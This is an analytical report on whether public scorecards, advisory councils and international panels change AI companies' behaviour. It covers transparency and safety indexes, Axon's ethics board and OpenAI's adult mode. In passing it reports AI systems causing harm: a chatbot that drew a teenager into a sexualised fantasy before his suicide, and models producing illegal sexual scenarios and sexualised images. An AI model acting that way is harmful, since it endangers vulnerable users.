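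AI21 Labs had more easy points available, but OpenAI still had 52 left to earn and chose to pursue almost none of them. The difference may be partly due to their customers. AI21 Labs sells to businesses, and some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers wanted to know about transparency. A person using ChatGPT to plan a holiday is unlikely to ask how many chips OpenAI used. Developers also worry about revealing secrets to competitors, and about lawsuits if they describe their training data.

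**Being named or being asked?** Eight of the 14 companies had been in the 2023 index and six were new. The eight averaged only one point more than the newcomers, but they should have done clearly better if the first round of publicity had made companies more open. In Gender Shades, by contrast, the companies new to the test did far worse than most of those already named.

So a request for a report seems to have mattered more than an earlier bad score. But the newcomers had all seen the first index and had volunteered. Cohere and Inflection, both in the 2023 index, declined to take part in the second. If the companies most annoyed by their scores dropped out, the comparison makes those that stayed look better than it should.

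**The fall.** The 2025 edition scored 13 companies, including four for the first time. These four did badly: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The nine companies that had also been in the 2024 edition averaged about 49. The 17-point fall therefore divides up roughly like this:

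- 8.5 points came from adding the four newcomers.
- 2.5 points came from losing five companies that had scored above average in 2024 as a group.
- 6 points came from lower scores among the nine companies in both editions, which fell from about 55 to 49.

Only the last part could show companies becoming more secretive, and it is hard to say how much of it does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. Many standards became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague list of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some standards became easier, such as those for which companies have to disclose only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

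The average for the nine also obscures large differences between them. IBM and Writer improved a lot, and IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. The other seven fell by an average of nearly 15 points, with Meta and Mistral accounting for about two-thirds of their combined decline.

**Mistral** fell from 55 to 18. It sent no report in 2025, so the researchers gathered the information themselves with help from an AI agent. They also scored a closed model, Mistral Medium 3, whereas in 2024 they had scored an open-weight one. Developers of open-weight models tend to disclose more about how they built them, and Mistral got no points in the part of the index that covers this. The lower score therefore reflects both less cooperation and a less open product. These are real changes in the company's behavior, but they don't mean that it withdrew information about its older model.

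**Meta** fell from 60 to 31, and those explanations don't apply, because it sent a report in both years and both of its models had open weights. In 2025 it scored zero on disclosing the safeguards it had trained into Llama 4 and on sharing data about how people use the model. New criteria may explain some of the drop, but Meta is probably the better example of a large developer that told the public less about its new flagship than about the old one. Ranking first in 2023 didn't prevent the decline.

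Other signs point to a real decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. The share of companies agreeing to send reports fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic, like Mistral, stopped sending one. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

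The index has most clearly influenced the companies that still take part. In 2025 the researchers sent all 13 companies a draft of their scores. The companies then clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points. Some replies only cleared up misunderstandings, but others contained new information. For example, protection of model weights was the weakest area in Wang and colleagues' study, but eight of the 13 companies now describe their protections, according to Wan and colleagues, who credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures.

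Five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked near the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top. If so, a scorecard can raise the worst performers to a mediocre standard but no higher. But these companies also have similar businesses and legal worries, so they might have adopted similar practices without any index.

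Companies rarely reveal why they change, so better evidence would probably have to come from inside them. Bommasani and colleagues describe Kogen's study of an older index that ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the publisher's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. There seems to be no equivalent study of an AI scorecard.

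### Have the AI Safety Index grades improved?

The AI Safety Index has appeared four times. Numerical scores, where given, are in brackets.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
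| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Some of these movements look like noise. It's hard to believe that DeepSeek became much more responsible in the second half of 2025 and then stopped. Three of the seven reviewers in July 2026 weren't on the panel a year earlier. Reviewers may also have judged Chinese companies differently once they had notes on Chinese regulation. The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because they used most of the same indicators and nearly the same panel.

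The first clear change came from OpenAI, which overtook Google DeepMind in the index in July 2025. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) attributes this partly to OpenAI publishing its whistleblowing policy and sharing information with the institute. Sharing the information was plainly a response to the index. Publishing the policy is weaker evidence of the index's influence, because OpenAI had been under pressure since journalists reported in 2024 on exit agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it.

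In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the new grades under a headline that singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Seven months later, Meta's grade had risen, while DeepSeek and xAI had received failing grades.

Meta climbed from sixth to fourth in the index, but this exaggerates its progress. Its July 2025 score would also have placed it fourth in July 2026, because xAI and Z.ai had dropped below that score. Meta did publish a more detailed safety framework, and it pays outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to catastrophic risks. But legal deadlines for safety frameworks were approaching, and they may have influenced Meta more than the index did.

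xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Ignoring the survey for the first time cost it marks, but the scandal over Grok's sexualised images and the gaps in its testing probably cost it more. The Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Four rounds of public grading hadn't fixed any of this, and the company had become less willing to talk to its graders.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half the companies now answer it, whereas at first there was almost no interest. Participation has grown since 2024, but not since December 2025, when five of eight companies answered (Cumming, 2025). In July 2026, five of nine did. Tegmark may know about internal discussions that outsiders can't see, but he also has an obvious interest in the index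 looking influential.

Yet the same edition found that the top four companies were backing away from their pledges to pause. Both claims could be true, since staff may use the survey to argue for a better whistleblowing policy while executives refuse to risk falling behind a competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since said they would support a slowdown or pause under some conditions. The institute notes that these conditions require several companies in several countries to stop together, and that nobody has offered to go first.

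The grades put little pressure on the companies to keep their pledges. All four scored higher in July 2026 than in July 2025, even though they had weakened the pledges by then. Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66. The reviewers complained that the weakened pledges had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but other improvements outweighed the effect on each company's overall grade.

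### What happened when lawmakers accused Google of breaking one promise?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers promised to assess the risks of their frontier models and to be open about how they did it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a safety report. It said the release was experimental, and it published a short model card about three weeks later.

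In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The dispute was partly about what counts as releasing a model. The lawmakers thought a promise about deployment should apply once the public can use the model, whatever the company calls it. This seems right, because an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one if as many people use it. But the Seoul text left companies some freedom over what to publish, so Google could defend itself without showing that its report had been prompt or complete.

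Wan and colleagues' findings support the complaint. They scored Google on Gemini 2.5 and did not include it among the four companies that had tested their models' risks before release and published the results at the time. They also gave Google no credit for disclosing which outsiders it had hired to evaluate risk. Google had submitted a report to the index and could contest its scores, so the researchers probably hadn't overlooked a document.

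Google published the model card four months before the letter, so the letter can't have caused its publication. Press criticism in the spring might have sped it up. Google also expanded its safety framework soon after the letter, adding the risk that a model could manipulate people. But Wan and colleagues connect that addition to the EU's code of practice, which lists the same risk. There is no good evidence that the letter changed Google's conduct, although it made Google defend a specific promise in public.

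### Which cases give the best evidence of cause and effect?

Ranked by how well the evidence supports the claim that naming caused the change, the order is roughly this:

1. **Gender Shades, for the fall in error rates.** It is the only case with a repeated measurement of the product and a group of unnamed companies to compare.
2. **The transparency index, for new disclosures.** The link to the index is very direct, since companies answered its questions and its draft scores. It ranks second because they were responding to a request at least as much as to bad publicity, and because disclosing a practice doesn't improve it.
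3. **The 2020 retreat from police facial recognition.** The change was large and three companies made it within days of each other, but the protests explain the timing much better than the audit does.
4. **The AI Safety Index.** Companies have become more willing to answer the survey since 2024. For anything more important, new laws and press scandals are at least as plausible a cause, and xAI moved in the wrong direction.
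5. **The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter.** The main disclosure came before the letter, and the later change to Google's framework has a better explanation.

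## What can an advisory council appointed by a company do?

Gender Shades and the safety scorecards evaluated products or policies that already existed. A company's own advisers may see a product while managers are still deciding whether to build it, when plans are usually easiest to change. But the company picks the advisers, decides what to show them and can usually ignore their recommendations.

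The arrangements vary widely, as four councils show. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025.

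| | Google | Axon | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members? | Google | Axon | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the rest | OpenAI |
| What could they see? | Google promised to bring them some of its hardest AI questions | Some products before launch | Disputed posts and Meta's reasons for its decisions | Plans that OpenAI chooses to discuss |
| Could they publish without permission? | Google planned to publish the report itself | In practice, yes | Yes | OpenAI announced no such right |
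| Did the company have to answer? | No | It had promised to consult them, but not to follow their advice | Yes, and rulings on single posts are binding | No |
| How did it end, or where does it stand? | Google dissolved it after nine days | Nine of 12 members resigned in June 2022 | Still running | Still running, with six of the original eight members listed by June 2026 |

### Google's nine-day council

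Google chose eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher and a former US diplomat. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) said the council would meet four times that year and Google would publish a summary of its discussions. Members could share general lessons from the work. The announcement did not authorize them to publish findings about a particular product or require Google to respond to them.

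Google ended the council on 4 April over disputes about its membership, before it could advise on anything. On 1 April, Google employees had published an open letter against council member Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, calling her views "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*). Thousands of employees backed the letter, and the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). Critics also worried about the influence of the defence industry (South China Morning Post, *Google scraps artificial intelligence 'ethics board' days after it was formed*).

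Google's choice was defensible, because a council that advises on technology used by almost everyone arguably needs some conservatives, and a company that lets its staff veto members may end up with advisers who all think alike. But Google had picked every member, so it took the blame for every choice. The staff who had helped to end Google's work on Project Maven a year earlier again had more influence than any outside expert.

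### What did Axon's board change?

Axon's board affected the company's products. After a year of meetings and research, it concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and it was particularly concerned about unequal performance across races and genders. It asked Axon not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Members later credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected social media data, but acknowledged that Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions.

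It's less clear how much Axon gave up. A body camera that misidentified an innocent person could have led an officer to use force, so the company had its own reasons to wait. The ban also didn't last. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition. Smith (2025) said in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology "was not ready for responsible use".

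The board had also objected that the technology was not *yet* reliable enough, so a new test doesn't necessarily contradict it. But expert vetting had been the board's job, and its former chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough vetting, testing or public debate, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada*.

The board had much less influence over armed drones. It spent more than a year considering a Taser-equipped drone, then voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only when it might keep an officer from firing a gun. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) explains that members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

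On 2 June 2022, after a gunman killed children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, publicly proposed placing Taser drones in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras around them. The board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Four days after the announcement, nine of the 12 members resigned.

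The same board, with much the same powers, got its way on facial recognition but not on drones, so its design can't explain the difference. The reason may be that Smith was already committed to the idea of a Taser drone. In his 2019 book, he had imagined one stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. Advisers probably have the most influence when managers haven't made up their minds.

### Resignation as a form of naming

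Council members publicly name a company when they resign and say what it did wrong. Journalists take notice partly because the company had vouched for these people's judgement. Axon had appointed the nine experts who resigned, so it could hardly dismiss them as ignorant or hostile. They also gave up their access and influence, which makes their criticism more believable than a letter whose signatories give up nothing.

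At Axon, only eight members had voted against the pilot, but nine resigned, so at least one of those who resigned had been willing to let it proceed. This makes the resignations a stronger signal, because the protest wasn't limited to people who opposed armed drones in any form. Members also objected to the surveillance in the new plan and to the way Axon had bypassed them.

A company can more easily attribute a single departure to personal disagreement. But an employee who resigns usually gives up a salary, while most council members keep their main jobs. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, that David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team. Robinson then argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Because he had worked at OpenAI, he could speak about its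 safety work with an authority that few outside critics have.

Council members can resign in protest only once. After that, they can no longer see the company's plans, and managers no longer have to worry about provoking them into leaving. Threatening to resign may therefore influence managers more than resigning does, provided that managers believe the threat. Resignations also leave a more compliant council, because the members who object most strongly are the most likely to go.

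Axon paused the drone programme. Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product", according to Government Fleet. EFF thanked both the board members and the people who had protested on social media, and it's hard to tell how much each group contributed to the pause. EFF wasn't a neutral observer, since its surveillance litigation director was one of the nine board members who resigned.

Axon remained interested in armed robots after the pause. In April 2023 the company said it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker that had developed a device to disorient people with noise as loud as a rifle. Axon said it had not shipped any Taser drones, but it told The Markup it was still exploring the concept. A foundation that owned Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to stop the work.

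Customers were unlikely to put pressure on Axon if its shareholders did not. Axon sells mainly to police forces and claims that more than 95% of US state and local agencies use its technology. A police department that depends on Axon's cameras and evidence storage would probably not switch suppliers over the resignation of some academics.

Axon also replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its members include community leaders and advocates of restorative justice, which tries to repair the harm that crime does instead of only punishing offenders. Including them partly addresses an earlier complaint by civil rights groups, who warned in a letter published by EFF (2018) that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people in the most heavily policed communities.

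But the new council seems to have less power. An Axon executive vice president led it when The Markup reported on it in 2023, and the company would not make members available for interviews. It reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The resignations seem to have delayed one product but removed the body best placed to object to the next one.

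### Meta's board can give orders, but only about posts

Some decisions of Meta's Oversight Board are binding. When the board rules that a post must come down or go back up, Meta has agreed to comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, so it can't immediately cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling.

In September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes, realistic AI-made fakes, of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. It also made nine recommendations, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026). It asked Meta, among other things, to prioritise reported AI content, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026).

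The binding part of the Oversight Board's decision was narrow. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* says the councillor's video should come down because it contains hate speech against refugees. The same reasoning might not cover a fake that misleads voters without attacking anyone. A broader change depends on the Board's recommendations, which Meta can refuse, although it has promised to answer them publicly.

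The Oversight Board's website (2024) has a public tracker for these recommendations, which is more than the other three councils offered. An adoption rate would need careful reading, though, because clarifying one sentence in Meta's rules and overhauling how the company finds deepfakes would each count as one recommendation.

The board can also criticise Meta without waiting for a case. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement by its co-chairs on Meta's handling of elections and of an Instagram account linked to "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content, while critics suspected suppression. Meta's own appointees had forced it to explain itself in public, although its explanation may not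 be true.

The board can order Meta to remove a fake video, but it has no similar power over the company's AI development, including how Meta trains models and when it releases them.

### Did OpenAI listen to its advisers?

OpenAI's advisers have influenced how some features work. Before the council formally existed, the company consulted several future members about parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says they helped decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It also says that OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits council experts with helping on a planned feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact.

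OpenAI was much less receptive to its council's advice on erotica. In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, although OpenAI had already told them that it planned to go ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. One member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The members feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks.

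The worry about children was well founded. OpenAI's age detection had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would mistake about 12 million of the company's roughly 100 million weekly under-age users for adults.

OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026. The council got the result it wanted but probably wasn't the main cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out, that some employees thought the feature didn't fit OpenAI's mission, and that investors saw little profit for the risk to the company's reputation. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly decisive.

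The advisers may still have given staff and investors better arguments. But OpenAI continued after the council unanimously objected in January, and stopped only when people with more power over it also objected. The public learned of the vote from a newspaper rather than from the council. Without that report, the public would have seen a council that helped with parental controls and had no disagreement with the company.

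### Expertise or respectability?

The best argument for these councils is that they give outsiders information they can't get any other way. Axon's departing council members wrote that they had seen what police suppliers were making and what they were "thinking about producing in the future". They used this knowledge to warn lawmakers and campaigners as well as the company. A scorecard based on published documents would have missed the drone pilot.

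Experts can also improve a product without power over the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts, a separate and much larger group than the council, helped retrain ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own measure, this cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. This partly answers the criticism in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, because OpenAI could get clinical advice elsewhere. However, a suicide prevention expert on the council would have been better placed to question the company's plans than one who helped train the model.

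Critics reply that a council makes a company look responsible whether or not anyone listens to it. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such bodies was "very problematic". Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, thought ethics was worthwhile but "law needs to be a backstop".

Axon's board shows that both sides have a point. It kept facial recognition off police cameras for years, while also making Axon look more careful than its competitors. The critics' case is stronger when a council never disagrees with the company in public, because outsiders can't tell whether its members are satisfied or being ignored.

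### Which design features made a difference?

Four councils are too few to prove much, especially since they dealt with different subjects. But the ones that changed decisions shared some features, and the failures often happened when one of those features was missing.

Timing seems to matter most. Axon's board gave its advice on facial recognition before the company had committed to a product, and OpenAI's experts advised on parental controls while the company was still designing them. By contrast, Altman had already announced adult mode when the council discussed it, and Smith announced the school drones without consulting his board, even though Axon had a rule that the company must do so before announcing a product. Such a rule would help only if the company faced consequences for breaking it.

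A council also needs its own way to publish, so that the company cannot withdraw its work. When Axon set up its board, it promised one or two public reports a year, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*. After the resignations, The Markup found that the board's reports seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website. They remain available because the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that Friedman founded, kept its own copies. The Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board* still includes the report on licence plate readers, with its 15 recommendations.

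Fewer companies have a duty to answer their council's advice, and Meta's duty to answer its board is the only clear case. A company with this duty must at least put its reasons for refusing advice in writing, which journalists and regulators can check later. Other companies can leave awkward advice unanswered and wait for people to forget it.

Independent leadership probably helps too. Friedman could speak against Axon because he worked for a university, while an Axon executive vice president who did so would risk their career.

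Even a council with all these features might not stop something a chief executive badly wants. Meta accepts binding rulings on single posts partly because removing one video has almost no effect on its business. None of these four councils has had the power to delay a frontier model.

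## Which international bodies name offenders, and do the AI panels?

Neither of the two main international panels on AI criticised a developer by name in its 2026 report. Other international bodies do name countries and companies, sometimes with large effects, and governments have retaliated against some of these bodies for doing so. An international body might be well suited to judging AI developers because no company can shut down a panel that governments set up. Google could end its advisory council after nine days because it had created it.

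### The two panels

The UN created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

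The panel must produce one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution limits it to non-military AI, so it can't examine the military work at Anthropic that the AI Safety Index reviewers called questionable.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than four months after it first met. The report's central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027.

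Bengio also chairs a separate project, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and dropped subjects the first edition had covered, like bias and copyright. Advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* describes principles for the project, including that it should acknowledge where experts disagree and why.

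### What did they write about companies?

The UN panel mentions many companies in neutral contexts. NVIDIA appears because it dominates the design of AI chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI appear in a chart of revenues. The panel also discusses Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find software flaws could help both attackers and defenders.

The United Nations report describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot drew him into a sexualised fantasy and encouraged him to join it. The panel quotes the chatbot's last messages but leaves out the company's name and calls the problem "an industry-wide challenge". The details match a widely reported lawsuit against Character.AI, so a reader could identify the company in a minute or two.

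The panel treats an annulled presidential election the same way. A footnote names Romania's Constitutional Court, which annulled the election, but the main text refers only to a "platform" that reportedly showed test accounts far more content supporting one candidate than a rival, a claim the platform disputed. The description fits TikTok. The panel also describes fake phone calls imitating "a sitting Head of State" without naming Joe Biden, so its caution extends beyond companies.

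Some caution is reasonable, since the panel isn't a court and the facts of both cases are in dispute. But it could have named the companies and included their denials, as newspapers routinely do.

Its criticism of developers as a group is much harsher. It says that developers largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". But no particular company has to answer this criticism, which blames careful and careless developers equally.

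Speakers at the launch were no more specific. Ressa warned that "the forces driving AI forward" were not the ones that would deliver its benefits, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, addressed governments instead, telling them "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

The International AI Safety Report comes closer to naming offenders. It includes a table of twelve developers' safety frameworks, and readers can find differences by comparing the entries. Meta's framework says not to release a model it rates as high risk, while Microsoft's requires further review and mitigations. xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores. But Bengio and colleagues don't grade the frameworks or say which is weakest. They also mention "uneven fulfilment" of earlier voluntary commitments without saying which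 companies fell short, although Wang and colleagues had already published each company's score on this.

A shortage of willing experts can't explain this, because three of the contributors have judged companies by name for bodies whose job was to do so. Malcolm Murray, one of the chapter leads, had helped SaferAI score the same twelve companies' frameworks. Rishi Bommasani, a member of the writing group, helps run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stuart Russell, a senior adviser, later sat on the panel that gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

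### Why do the findings stay general?

Part of the answer is in the UN resolution, which asks the panel for reports that synthesise existing research and are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel therefore has no power to demand documents or investigate a company, but that wording does not forbid naming one. "This company released a model without a safety report" is a statement of fact rather than a policy recommendation, and plenty of existing research names companies.

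The need for governments' consent probably matters more. Negotiations began in January 2025, and countries had reviewed the draft at least five times by mid-May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States and China probably would not both have accepted it if the panel's job had included judging their companies.

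Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have some say over how the panel was run, and more say over who joined it. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they settled for a vague resolution. They agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, although four of its members work mainly for American ones.

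Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports and can object to sentences they find awkward. The AI panel is more independent. Its findings don't need approval from governments or the UN, so a government can't simply strike a company's name out of a draft.

Governments do have slower ways to influence the panel. They appoint its members and pay for much of its work through voluntary contributions. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In a 2027 review, the General Assembly can also reconsider whether the panel should continue. The panel's next report is due the same year, and accusing a company from a powerful country then could hurt its chances of being renewed.

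The United States objected to the panel before it had published anything. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," its representative said, according to the Inquirer, adding that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. She also complained that the choice of members had not been transparent. Since most frontier developers are American, the US government would probably see even a well-supported accusation against one of them as confirmation of its fears.

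The panel's members also have to reach "broad consensus" on the report, though nobody has to endorse every point. Forty people from dozens of countries can more easily agree that safety testing is inadequate than on which developer's testing is worst.

The International AI Safety Report depends on companies as well as governments. Eight of the twelve developers in its table, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also reviewed the draft. Company reviewers can correct real mistakes, and there is no sign that they had anything removed. But its writers have some reason not to embarrass reviewers whose useful comments they will want next year.

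Scientific panels also have a good reason to avoid naming companies. Governments that distrust one another need some facts they can all accept. If a panel condemned DeepSeek, China might dismiss everything else the panel wrote, and the United States might do the same if it condemned xAI. A panel may do more good by convincing both governments that a danger is real than by telling the public which company is most to blame.

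### Lists that name countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has named countries with weak controls since 2000. Its first list contained 15 countries and territories. None was a member at the time, so none could vote on its own listing. FATF has since listed members too, including Turkey and South Africa.

FATF now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses, and a shorter "black list" of those it considers most dangerous to the financial system. Assessors judge each country against published recommendations and let its government comment on the draft assessment. A grey-listed country receives an action plan and can leave the list once FATF confirms that the country has carried it out. Pakistan had to complete 34 items and spent more than four years on the list before leaving in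 October 2022.

FATF can't fine anyone, so the pressure comes largely from banks and investors. In an International Monetary Fund study, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The listing may not have caused all of that reduction, because corruption or conflict could lead to a listing and also frighten investors away.

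An earlier study, *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Kudrle, 2009), found no substantial and consistent effect on banking investment in the havens. One possible reason is that a blacklist shows people who want secrecy where to find it. A list of unsafe AI models could similarly help users find a model that refuses nothing.

Listed countries seem to change their laws. Morse (2019) found that FATF's list made countries quicker to criminalise terrorist financing. But countries complain that politics affects who gets listed. In 2021 India's foreign minister reportedly credited his government's efforts with keeping Pakistan on the grey list, which Pakistan took as proof of its claim that the listing was political.

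In the US State Department's annual *Trafficking in Persons Report*, one government judges all the others. The report sorts countries into tiers by how well they fight human trafficking, with a "watch list" just above the bottom tier. Kelley and Simmons (2015) found in *Politics by Number* that countries were more likely to criminalise trafficking once the United States included them in the report, and also when it put them on the watch list. The United States can withhold some aid from countries in the bottom tier, so the watch list is partly a warning, and it is hard to separate the effect of embarrassment from the fear of losing money. A new law also doesn't necessarily reduce trafficking.

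Governments with low ratings, such as Cuba's, have called the ratings political, and they have a point. Reuters reported in 2015 that the State Department's trafficking experts had disagreed with its diplomats over the ratings of 17 countries that year and had won only three of those disputes. Malaysia moved out of the bottom tier while it was negotiating a trade deal with the United States. If a government rated AI developers, its trade officials might well want to influence the ratings too.

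### Bodies that name companies

The OECD's National Contact Points, government offices that hear complaints about companies, sometimes publish findings against them. In 2009 the British office found that the mining company Vedanta had failed to consult an indigenous community properly about a planned mine in India. Vedanta rejected the finding. India refused permission for the mine the following year, but it had its own inquiry, so the British finding probably wasn't decisive.

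In a later British case, Privacy International and other groups complained in 2013 that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. In conclusions published two years later, the office couldn't confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it found that the company's human rights policies and checks fell short of the OECD's standards. This is a useful model for AI because an outsider may be unable to prove that a developer's system caused a particular harm, but can still show that the developer took too few precautions.

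The UN human rights office has published a much more controversial list, of companies involved in certain activities in Israeli settlements. The UN Human Rights Council requested it in 2016, by 32 votes to none with 15 abstentions. The office wrote to companies before naming them. Its first list, published in 2020, contained 112 companies, including Airbnb, Booking.com and Motorola Solutions. By September 2025 the list had grown to 158.

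Some investors have used the database. The Norwegian pension fund KLP sold its holdings in 16 companies in 2021, including Motorola Solutions, over their links to settlements. The database's effect on companies' own behaviour is less clear. General Mills sold its stake in an Israeli joint venture in 2022, and the UN removed General Mills from the database the next year. Campaigners claimed a victory, but the company presented the sale as part of its business strategy.

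Israel condemned the database as a blacklist and suspended ties with the UN human rights office. Critics also object that it covers only one conflict, although companies do business in other occupied territories. This narrow scope makes the list easier to dismiss as a campaign against Israel, even if every entry is correct. An AI body that graded only American companies, or only Chinese ones, would face the same complaint.

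| List or verdict | Who decides? | What can follow? | A common objection |
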